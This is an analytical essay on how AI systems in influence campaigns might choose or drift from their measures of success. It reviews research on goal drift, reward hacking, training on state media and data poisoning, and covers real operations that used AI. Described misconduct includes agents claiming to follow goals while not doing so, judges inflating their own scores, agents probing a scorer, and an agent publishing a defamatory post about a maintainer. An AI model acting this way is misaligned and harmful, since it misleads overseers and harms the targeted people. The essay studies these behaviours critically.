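In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation to test newer models. One version of the instructions required agents to use their entire budget, including the shares they already held, and another left this requirement out. Without it, agents often wrote as if they were following the goal while keeping some money in the wrong shares. Most models changed little between versions. GPT-5-mini changed the most, following the goal consistently with the requirement and struggling without it. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the agents were unsure what the instruction meant or read it in a way that suited preferences they already had.

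This was a small gap in a task with an obvious score, and the official's order leaves much more open to interpretation. Neither IO Factory nor the Southern California simulation tested how a system would interpret such an order, because the researchers chose the measures in both. The nearest case from a real operation may be Dark Clark, whose operators relied on models for evidence of success by asking them to find incidents the operators could take credit for.

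### A model that grades its own work

The pact system might use one copy of a language model to write posts and another to read the replies and rate how much doubt they express. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar arrangement on 23 personal essays written for college applications, with one model as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Human annotators, who had studied or taught the humanities, then scored the versions with the same rubric.

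When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge's scores rose far above those of the human annotators, whose scores fell for the last version. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. A copy of the judge that was given each essay without the earlier rounds produced scores close to the human ones. The gap was also clear when author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, but it was not statistically significant when one was given more than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the model to misread the rubric in the same way in both roles.

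The judge and the annotators agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the annotators saw little improvement after the first rewrite, or even a decline. Deciding whether a father has begun to doubt an ally is more like judging depth than checking punctuation, so the result is a bad sign for a campaign that grades itself. IO Factory apparently uses Gemma as both author and judge, which raises the same concern. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both old now, and GPT-4 already inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did.

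### Learning from the audience's reactions

Systems can learn from an audience without any change to the model's parameters. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose task is to increase engagement on Twitter. It looks up its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which increases engagement but also toxicity, which nobody asked for. A test that gives a model one fixed question at a time would miss this, because the harm builds up as the agent reacts to its own results. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could also learn to game a task's specification by reflecting on repeated attempts, with no special training.

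METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded in August that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded their work.

Other systems use reactions to retrain the model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love" reactions from its users, a measure chosen by its developers. Messages with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" had often received these reactions, and the most strongly optimised version began to overuse such phrases as an easy way to earn them. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some cases it said goodbye repeatedly. A version that gave the reactions less weight reached 2.0% without the repetition.

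### Training for sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what else changes when a model learns to win over an audience. El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the election task, a model read a real candidate's biography and wrote competing campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters, all GPT-4o-mini with different personas, gave their thoughts and picked the statement they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' thoughts. The sales task used Amazon product descriptions, and the social media task used news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

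In the tests, the simulated audience compared messages from the trained and untrained models, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. These results are for text feedback, and the gain is in percentage points above the 50% that a tie would give.

| Task and model | Gain | Harm checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
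| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric in the election task also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's statements and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's. These changes occurred even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

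The paper's headline figures make the harm sound larger than it was. The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but in the paper's main results these figures come from different models. Llama had the 4.9% gain, while the 22.3% increase came from Qwen under the simpler training method, which gained only 2.4 points. The disinformation count also includes small errors, such as a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the figure in the source article was at least 78.

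Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its engagement rose, so a model can become more engaging without producing more disinformation. The results also depended on how El and Zou simulated the audience. When they described the simulated people with demographic facts such as age and income instead of biographies, the trained models still won more often, and populism and misleading sales claims increased, but election disinformation did not change on average.

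Real people also preferred the trained Llama's version of the sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou did not run the same test on campaign statements or social media posts. They point out that real users have outside knowledge and can punish invented claims, which might reduce the problem.

El and Zou chose sales, votes and engagement as the measures, so their models did not set their own criteria. Their experiment supports the claim that the chosen measure steers a model's behaviour, sometimes in ways nobody asked for. If invented details help a message win, training can teach the model to invent them. When they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safety checks rejected the election task. Those checks would not apply to someone training an open-weight model on their own machines.

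### Intermediate goals that outlive their purpose

The pact system may decide that the conscript's mother needs a large following before anyone will listen to her views on the allies. Once she has enough followers, it should stop collecting them. AI safety researchers use the term "intrinsification" for when a system instead adopts such a means as a permanent goal.

Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of this in their trading simulation. An agent's real goal might be to reduce emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions and sell its shares in the most polluting companies. The agent had to notice for itself when the fund had reached that size. All four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, drifted further from the real goal after spending longer on the temporary one. The researchers counted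 failure to sell the polluting shares as drift through inaction.

The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested recognised when to switch, and most drifted only a little afterwards, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. The models had much more trouble when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had already missed the switch. After a long temporary phase, most put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

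An influence campaign could go wrong in the same way, by changing only partly. The system might write a new plan to focus on broken promises and assign new accounts to it, while hundreds of older accounts keep complaining about the cost. Anyone who read only the plan would wrongly think the whole campaign had changed course.

In these experiments, people wrote both the temporary goal and the rule for abandoning it. A goal-revising system would have to write both on its own, so the trading results are only indirect evidence about such systems.

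### Drift within a group

When several agents share a campaign, one agent's record becomes part of the next one's instructions. Menon and colleagues tested this by having other models continue for ten steps from a record in which GPT-4o-mini had gradually given up on maximising profits over 30 steps. All of these models had stayed almost perfectly on goal when they started fresh under the same pressure. After inheriting the record, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted even further from the goal. Models that reason before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently.

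Each condition had only ten runs, and the results varied a lot from run to run. A similar experiment, in which agents ranked patients in a simulated emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, the arrangement is realistic for a large campaign, where an operator might use a cheap model for most accounts and an expensive one for planning. The expensive model would then plan from a log in which the cheap one had counted replies as successes for months.

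In the trading experiment, one agent passes a task to another, which is simpler than a crowd. Hashemi and Macy studied a crowd on Chirper.ai, a platform similar to X where every user is a language-model agent with a memory and a personality, and no person intervenes. They found strong social influence among the agents, so a habit could spread between them without anyone ordering it. But those agents had no shared campaign, so the study can't show whether a group would change its measure of success. The Southern California operators did share a campaign, and in their strategy meetings they kept recommending whatever had already drawn engagement, a guide to success they took from the researchers' summaries.

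### Whether the operator can keep control of the measure

An operator could avoid many of these problems by naming the measure himself. The official, for example, could narrow his order by adding that only a quarterly survey counts. Explicit instructions help. Arike and colleagues found that telling agents to pursue one goal and completely ignore the other significantly reduced drift in all four models. But a campaign that posts every day needs feedback more often than every three months, so the system would choose its own interim measure unless the official had named one too. A measure would also still steer the campaign even if a person chose it, as El and Zou's models show.

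The system also has to treat the official's measure as binding. Menon and colleagues gave agents a standing instruction to maximise profits, then a message telling them to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the standing instruction in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the message. In a ministry where several people write to the same system, the most recent request might replace the agreed measure of success without anyone noticing.

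The official could instead let the system propose a measure and review it, perhaps only a few times in a campaign. If he has to approve every change, the system no longer sets its criterion alone. But he would need to check more than the system's account of itself, because agents in the trading simulation often described themselves as following the goal when their holdings showed they were not. If the system also learns from his approval, his approval becomes the measure, and the weekly report may fill with whatever he likes to read. In the essay experiment, the judge that had not seen the earlier rounds stayed closest to human opinion, which suggests that a reviewer does better when he has not seen earlier rounds either.

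A good model may infer a sensible measure without any help, and this objection is harder to answer. If asked how to tell whether support for a treaty had fallen, a current model would very likely propose a survey and might well warn against counting replies. The trend in the experiments also supports the objection. GPT-4 inflated its grades less than GPT-3.5, and nearly every newer model in the trading simulation kept to its goal under pressure that had made older models depart from theirs. Those newer models date from 2025, so today's may do better still. However, Pan, Jones and colleagues reported that neither prompting nor greater scale solved the feedback problem they studied, although their models dated from 2024 or earlier.

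Even a very capable model may lack the data for the best measure of success. A system that can read replies but has no survey data has to use the replies, even if it can identify surveys as the better measure. It also has to weigh outcomes that the official never mentioned. For example, a narrative might lower support for the pact by one point and lead to attacks on a minority, and the system has to count that as a success, a failure or something in between. The system makes that choice even if it infers the answer the official would have given, in which case the delegation has done no harm.

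### A bad measure or a different end

In the invented example, the system that counts replies still pursues the official's goal but measures success badly. It promotes the humiliation story because all its data suggest that the story works. In the selection model too, the system tries to find the messages with the greatest true effect, and it chooses poorly only because of noise.

The earlier test for a replaced end, showing the system the polls, works best when the measure is in the system's plan or memory, where new information can correct it. The test is less reliable when training has built the measure into the model's parameters. Suppose an operator showed El and Zou's trained Llama a survey in which readers said its invented details had put them off. The model might keep inventing details because that is now how it writes. It would be odd to say that it had adopted a new end, but the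 survey would not have fixed the problem, and the operator would have to retrain or replace the model.

Some models in the trading experiments correctly identified the goal but still failed to act on it. A system could likewise read the polls, explain accurately that the humiliation story has backfired, and leave the accounts that spread it running. The official would learn more from watching what those accounts post over the next few weeks than from asking the system what it is trying to achieve.

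## How a system could choose the narratives it promotes

A system can only use its measure of success to rank narratives it has already generated. Before the pact system can compare the story about costs with the story about broken promises, it has to generate both and pass over many others. The official's order doesn't specify a story, so what the system writes first will depend on what it reads about the neighbouring country, what it counts as success, and what its training has made it likely to write.

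### Narratives and wording

An operator can promote a chosen narrative without lying. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) points out that Russian state media covering the war in Ukraine emphasise who controls a territory, while Ukrainian state media emphasise whose it is under international law. A writer could state either accurately and in any style, but someone who read only about control would get a different idea of who is in the wrong than someone who read only about the law.

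Rewriting an operation's posts in another style or language doesn't change the narrative if the posts still connect the same events and blame the same people.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation in which AI seems to have handled mainly the wording. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts that it linked to people in Israel. Some were automated and used AI to write many comments tailored to individual posts, to make the operation's main accounts look popular. The narratives varied by country, with partisan content in Togo and Gabon, anti-government messages in Iran and Angola, and anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns in France, Britain and Australia. Meta thinks the operators worked for several clients, who presumably chose the narratives. The comments alone aren't enough to establish who chose them, because a model that had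 chosen the narratives itself might have written the same comments.

### Current events and the audience's reactions

Operators often choose narratives to fit the political calendar. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign known for imitating news websites, stopped its daily activity on Meta's platforms in late January 2026. It returned in March with Hungary as a new target, shortly before an election there, and claimed that the opposition Tisza party would make shadowy deals with Brussels. In late May it went back to targeting France and Germany. An AI system that read the news could make a similar switch within hours. In the pact campaign, a fatal accident during an allied exercise would probably lead the system to stop writing about the budget and start writing about the soldiers' deaths.

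Operators also survey their audience directly. Meta attributes one network to a Russian public relations firm and ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government. The network promoted favourable articles about the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev to Americans while running surveys on whether they viewed him positively. Some of its surveys also tried to change opinion, by asking leading questions and supplying "statistics" for later advertisements.

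*Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes a more automated version called "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post messages that an AI system has varied for them. Another AI system watches for emerging narratives and tracks how the posts perform, and the organiser's instructions change in response.

A system that learns from online reactions may misjudge public opinion, though. Schroeder and colleagues, writing about Mali and Ethiopia, warn that observers who gauge opinion from social media can mistake a fabricated consensus among internet users for national opinion. They cite an estimate that only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025. That minority includes many journalists, officials and teachers, so an operator might still want to reach it, but would be wrong to treat it as the whole public.

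Some of the audience may also be bots. Channel 12, an Israeli broadcaster, reported in January that about half of the politically active accounts on Israeli social media were bots, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots*. It is unclear how Channel 12 arrived at that figure, but if it is roughly right, a system that picked its stories from Israeli discussions would take some of them from other people's bots.

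### The success criterion and the model's first guesses

The system then uses its success criterion to choose among the candidates, as with the humiliation story. A system that has to show results by Friday will also prefer stories tied to this week's news, because a story that slowly makes people doubt an ally would look like a failure for months.

A system makes some of its choices before it has any results. In IO Factory, the first estimates of how well each narrative might work came from the model and from whatever it had read about the simulated population. A bad first estimate can last a long time if the system only publishes the narratives it already rates highest.

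Suppose the pact system considers two stories, one saying that the pact provokes the enemy and the other that it takes away the country's independence. The system guesses that 3% of readers will reply to the provocation story and 1% to the independence story. The true rates are 1% and 2%. It gives each guess the weight of 1,000 imaginary readers and updates it as real readers respond:

estimated rate = (imaginary replies + real replies) / (imaginary readers + real readers)

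The system publishes the provocation story because that story has the higher estimated reply rate. After 10,000 real readers and 100 replies, the estimate has fallen to 130/11,000, or about 1.18%. After a million readers, it is about 1.002%. On average it never falls below 1%, which is still the estimate for the independence story, so the system never tries the story that would have drawn twice as many replies. If it had shown both stories equally, the independence story's estimate would have overtaken the provocation story's after about 2,000 readers each.

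A system that deliberately tries unpromising stories avoids this trap. It still can't test a story that the model never suggests.

### IntelEye

The closest real case involves IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. On 18 September 2026, the New York Times reported that AI agents run by IntelEye had joined online arguments about Israel's October election. The agents ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. The article also described state-backed Iranian and Chinese campaigns that used agents.

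Maor Sellek, a founder of the company, said the company had bought about 10,000 social media accounts and that the agents operated about 1,000 of them. Ynet reports that he also said the model had chosen the topics and texts without direct human involvement. Some posts supported the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and others opposed him.

If Sellek is right, the model also chose the narratives, because no person was involved between the choice of topic and the finished text. But his is the only public account of how the agents worked, and a company accused of interfering in an election has a reason to say that a machine picked the content. The press reports also don't give the agents' instructions. IntelEye may have told them to discuss Israeli politics and left the rest open. Or the agents may have settled on the election because the feeds they read were full of it, as Israeli feeds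 would be in an election year.

The dates are uncertain too. The Indian Express, which published a shortened version of the New York Times article, places the activity in the summer, while Ynet reports that it drew the attention of American intelligence at the beginning of the year. Without dated posts, outsiders can't check whether the agents followed the news.

Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns. He said the work was defensive research, meant to show how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to improve detection. A Meta spokesman said the work looked like a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms, and that Meta's automated systems had removed most of the accounts.

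These two versions of events conflict less than they seem to. Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour covers a researcher's fake accounts as well as a propagandist's, so IntelEye could have broken it even if it was running an experiment. The people who argued with its accounts were about to vote and had not agreed to be in a study.

Sellek conceded that, in hindsight, the company should have told the platforms. This omission somewhat weakens his defence. A detection test might need secrecy while it runs, but the platforms were best placed to use the results, and IntelEye could have told them afterwards.

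Ynet also links IntelEye to the Israeli commercial operation in Meta's report. According to The Times of Israel, that operation was a separate effort, the other Israeli campaign in the New York Times article. Meta's findings about clients and tailored narratives are therefore not evidence of what IntelEye was doing.

### What posting on both sides could mean

A campaign that wanted Netanyahu to win would not normally attack him, so the mix of posts supporting and attacking him may have served another aim, such as making the argument angrier. The Internet Research Agency similarly organised opposing rallies in Houston in 2016. Ynet says the IntelEye posts were intended to create engagement and inflame the debate, but it does not name its source.

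Alternatively, engagement may have been a proxy measure. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of the investigation, reports that the agents left comments to boost engagement and that Sellek said they were not very successful. Comments on either political side can draw replies, so a system that learned from replies might defend Netanyahu under one video and attack him under the next if that made people answer. But the report does not make clear whether IntelEye chose engagement as a measure or whether the agents used any measure when they picked their stories.

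The operators may not have used a set narrative. A language model that answers each post in context can take whichever side the conversation suggests. If each account had its own character, some would support the prime minister and others oppose him, as real Israelis do. Operators who were testing whether agents can pass as people would have no reason to care which side the agents took.

The history of the accounts could help an investigator choose between these explanations:

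| Explanation | What the history might show |
|---|---|
| An aim to inflame the debate | The agents keep returning to divisive subjects, even when few people reply |
| Engagement as a proxy measure | The mix of stories moves towards whatever drew replies earlier |
| No measure of success | The mix follows the news or the accounts' characters and ignores results |
| Two clients with opposite interests | Two groups of accounts each stay loyal to one side |

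If Sellek's denial is true, it rules out the last explanation. Of the others, engagement as a proxy has slightly more support because he mentioned engagement, though he was apparently describing the purpose of the comments. An agent can leave comments to boost engagement without learning from the replies. The posts on both sides are evidence against a simple aim of re-electing or removing Netanyahu, unless one side's posts greatly outnumbered the other's. None of the news reports gives the proportions.

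### State media in the training data

A model's first guesses depend partly on its training data, some of which comes from governments. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of how this happens. The studies focus on China, where the researchers could trace some newspaper articles to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

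Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large open collection of training text, for documents that shared long passages with either the scripted articles or articles from a state-approved app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked only those sites would miss most of the material.

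Li and colleagues instead searched another collection, FineWeb-2, for the web addresses of state media outlets, and put the Chinese share at only 0.2%. The two results agree closely, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, but the collections differ and the match may be partly luck.

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on three kinds of Chinese document. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions asked in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted state media on similar subjects or on ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but smaller effect. The original model agreed that China is an autocracy when asked, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles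 it answered that China is a democracy.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models train on, so Waight and colleagues compared those models' answers in two languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and gave them, unlabelled, to nine research assistants. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. The gap was bigger for larger models. When another model judged the answers, it rated the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

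The last study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders. In countries with less press freedom, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each study could have other explanations, and they base their argument on how well all six studies fit together.

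State media makes up little of the English text used for training. Li and colleagues report that it fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Among those state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%, so controlled outlets supplied about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025. Much of the recent change happened because independent publishers stopped letting web crawlers copy their pages. The rise from 39% to 93% is also based on applying 2025 labels to earlier years, and those labels count the US government's own broadcasters, including Voice of America, as controlled. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

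The problem is larger in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. Not all of these pages come from controlled outlets, and in some other languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori, the share is high because of an independent public broadcaster.

For the pact campaign, this could work against the operator. Suppose the neighbour's government supports the pact and controls most of the news in a language that few foreigners speak. A model that plans the campaign in that language might start out more favourable to the pact than the official is. It could still follow his order, since models can criticise what they would otherwise praise, but this bias might affect the details. For example, it might blame the allies for a failed exercise and spare the defence minister. The same order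 could produce different stories if the model planned in the official's own language. No experiment has tested this directly. Waight and colleagues only measured models' answers to questions.

Taking the safety training out of an open-weight model would not remove this kind of bias, because that training did not cause it. Waight and colleagues cite work suggesting that developers can't easily remove the effect of particular training texts without damaging the model.

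A system can also pick up a government's view while it works, because many systems search for documents before they answer. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues found that retrieving a country's state media shifted a model's answers towards that country's claims. English-language outlets, which write for foreigners, had the strongest effect. A system that gathers background on the pact before planning its campaign could be affected in the same way, whatever its training data contained.

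### The Pravda network

Chinese newspapers print scripted articles mainly for Chinese readers, and Waight and colleagues think the effect on language models has so far been unintentional. The Pravda network may be a deliberate attempt to influence the models. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and counted more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material across Europe.

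In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, the former CIA officer Anthony Vinci claims that the network aims to make chatbots repeat Russian propaganda to people who trust them. He cites NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks false information online, which found that the network published over 3.6 million stories in 2024. NewsGuard's researchers then tested chatbots and found that they regularly gave users the network's propaganda.

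These tests are good evidence that the stories can reach people through chatbots, but weaker evidence that the network has changed the models themselves. A chatbot that searches the web for an obscure rumour will find whichever sites discuss it, and if only Pravda sites do, it may repeat them. The same chatbot might ignore those sites when asked about something that newspapers have covered well. Showing an effect from training would require comparing models trained with and without the Pravda stories, or at least repeating the questions with web search turned off. Vinci does not cite either kind of test.

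A company can quickly block its chatbot from retrieving pages from a list of websites, but it is much harder to remove the effect of text the model has already been trained on.

Some experiments make it seem plausible that planted stories could affect a model through its training data. *Puppets or partners?* cites research in which 25 to 100 harmful examples in a fine-tuning set of 5,000 (0.5% to 2%) were enough to change the behaviour of models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were more susceptible. Fine-tuning is later training that adjusts a finished model, and it uses far less data than the original training. A propagandist can put stories on the open web much more easily than into a developer's fine-tuning set, but on the web they are mixed in with trillions of other words.

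Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence language models most when it produces a great deal of one kind of content, repeats key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and is spoken mostly in one country. The Pravda network produces a great deal of content, but in dozens of languages, so its stories in English or French are probably too small a share of the training text to influence models much. Its stories in languages with little other text could have more influence.

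*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model meant to serve European languages more equally, reports filtering Russian-language data with particular care, partly because of Portal Kombat. It also argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so even a faithful copy of Russian websites would be one-sided. Filtering gives developers some influence over which narratives the model learns, influence that would otherwise go to whoever publishes the most.

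### Influence that nobody requested

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun chose a target and a narrative, apparently without anyone asking it to influence people. The agent offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the task was open only to human contributors.

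The agent answered with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. According to Willison (2026), the agent accused him of "prejudice" in the post. Shambaugh wrote that the post used the language of oppression, and its title, which called the story one of gatekeeping in open source, fits his description. The agent had turned a dull disagreement over a contribution rule into a story about a powerful insider keeping out a newcomer. People often tell that story online, and a language model could easily have learned it there.

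The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source scientific software, said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, and apologised. In his account of the statement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Shambaugh writes that the operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh also notes that the operator never explained why he left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

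The operator's claim is hard to verify. Shambaugh puts the chance that a human was posing as an AI at 5%, according to Slashdot. He thinks the most likely explanation is that the file describing the agent's personality was "primed for drama" and that the agent then researched, wrote and published the attack on its own.

That file makes it hard to tell whether the agent chose its own goal or only a means to the operator's goal, which was to contribute useful code. If the agent attacked Shambaugh to get its code accepted, it chose only a means, and a bad one, because publicly insulting volunteers rarely makes them friendlier. But the file also contained the line "Don't stand down". An agent following that line might have published the post to prove itself right, even with no hope of changing Shambaugh's decision. It would then have been pursuing a second goal, which somebody had written into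 the file.

The operator said he could not tell which model had added or changed some of the lines in the file. He suspected the lines had drifted after he connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If a model wrote "Don't stand down" into its own standing instructions and later acted on it, that would be a small, real example of an agent changing its own objectives. If the operator wrote it, the agent chose only whom to attack, what story to tell and when to publish. The available evidence does not show who wrote the line, so it supports the second, more modest reading.

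The episode also produced false text that the agent did not write. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the news site Ars Technica covered the attack and attributed to him sentences he had never written. The site later admitted that an AI tool had invented them. Shambaugh guesses that the tool could not open his blog, which blocks AI agents, and made up plausible quotations instead.

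In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had used false identities to pressure a maintainer. This is closer to an influence operation than the matplotlib case, because false identities hide who is applying the pressure. The maintainer would think several people were pressuring him, when all the pressure came from software. In the matplotlib case, MJ Rathbun published under the name it had used all along.

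Here the agents seem to have chosen a means. People normally pressure a maintainer to get a decision out of him, and inventing supporters increases the pressure. An agent could do both while faithfully pursuing an ordinary task, if the task needed his consent and nobody had ruled out deceiving him.

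## How much real operations have left to AI

MJ Rathbun's operator wanted the agent to contribute code and says he never asked it to influence anyone. People who do run influence operations have mostly decided the aim, the client and the political line themselves, and have left the writing and some of the day-to-day running of accounts to AI. The evidence comes from observers who each see only part of an operation. A company that hosts a model can read an operator's instructions but cannot track the material once it is published. A social media platform can see the accounts and the reactions to them, but usually not which software wrote a post or who instructed it.

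### A model that decided when to comment

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) described a commercial service that used the company's model, Claude, to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. It also wrote the comments in a suitable language, drafted instructions for image generators and judged the resulting images.

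The operator gave each persona its politics and kept a separate set of narratives for each client, all of whom were outside the United States. According to The Hacker News (2025), the accounts promoted moderate political views that supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests. Anthropic thought the narratives looked like those of state campaigns but did not confirm a link to any government. The operator also seems to have chosen what counted as success, since he preferred long-term engagement to viral posts.

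Claude therefore wrote the messages and had some control over the audience, because choosing which posts to answer affects who sees the reply. These decisions were small. Most people could guess, for example, how a persona that supports the Emirati government would react to criticism of it.

The evidence that Claude made these choices is strong, because Anthropic could see both the requests and the answers. But it published only a summary, so outsiders can't tell how often the operator overruled the model. The evidence about effects is much weaker. Anthropic says the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but liking a user's post counts as engagement even if the user never notices.

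### A propaganda site before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of AI on DCWeekly, a propaganda outlet with ties to Russia that posed as an American news site. DCWeekly mostly copied articles from other outlets until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them.

After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in which Americans read articles from before and after the change. The later articles were about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. The site had increased its output without an obvious loss of quality, as Goldstein and colleagues had predicted in 2023.

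People still chose the political line, and the model rewrote other people's stories to fit it. Some of the published articles accidentally included the model's description of its instructions, which were to be cynical about the US government and NATO and to present Russia and several Republican politicians favourably.

This is better evidence than a laboratory test of invented propaganda because the operators wrote their own instructions and published the results. But the study compares one site with its own past, so a larger budget or new staff could explain part of the growth. Like other persuasion experiments, the survey can't show how many people would have found the site on their own.

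### Six operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table below shows how the operators of six of them divided the work between themselves and AI. The last column gives Anthropic's rating of each operation on the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | What people supplied | What Claude did | Category |
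|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | The political angle, which changed with the client | Wrote or rewrote articles, of which the sites published at least 8,913 in about 20 languages | Two |
| A platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, sold by an Istanbul technology company | The politicians to help or attack, and electoral data | Helped build voter targeting for all 222 constituencies and software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
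| A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Topics and talking points | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts, and advised on which employees to dismiss | Four |
| Four people producing material for Russian state media | Source material and the editorial line | Wrote articles, captions, headlines and voice-over scripts | Not given |
| Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda institutions | State doctrine and the general aims | Drafted campaign plans, manuals, personas and lists of targets | Three |
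| Fake news supporting Bangladesh's Awami League | The party line, the rural audience and the tone | Invented at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |

The Bangladeshi operation needed the least human work. A program prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines and three detailed stories, with instructions for matching images. At that batch size, the known output came from about 100 batches. Other software turned the stories into videos and queued them for publication, sometimes a month or more in advance. Anthropic says the operation ran "semi-autonomously with minimal human oversight".

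But a video queued a month ahead can't reflect how viewers reacted to yesterday's. The operator had already chosen the party, its enemies and the audience, and Claude filled in the stories. Although the system saved labour and could be left running, it counts only as AI-assisted content production on the four-level ladder because it decided so little.

In the Malaysian case, people set the success criterion. The operators' dashboards tracked likes and views, and a setting fixed how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. This was a bad criterion because an operation can meet it without any voter watching anything. Anthropic could not verify the numbers on the dashboards.

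The Iranian institutions gave Claude work closer to the highest-level decisions. For a programme they called "soft war" or "cognitive warfare", they used the model to produce planning documents that would otherwise have needed a staffed office. The documents included a nine-part portfolio for influence abroad, early-warning procedures and schedules for amplifying posts. If an official asks a model for a campaign plan and adopts it unread, the model has in practice chosen the audience and the intermediate objectives.

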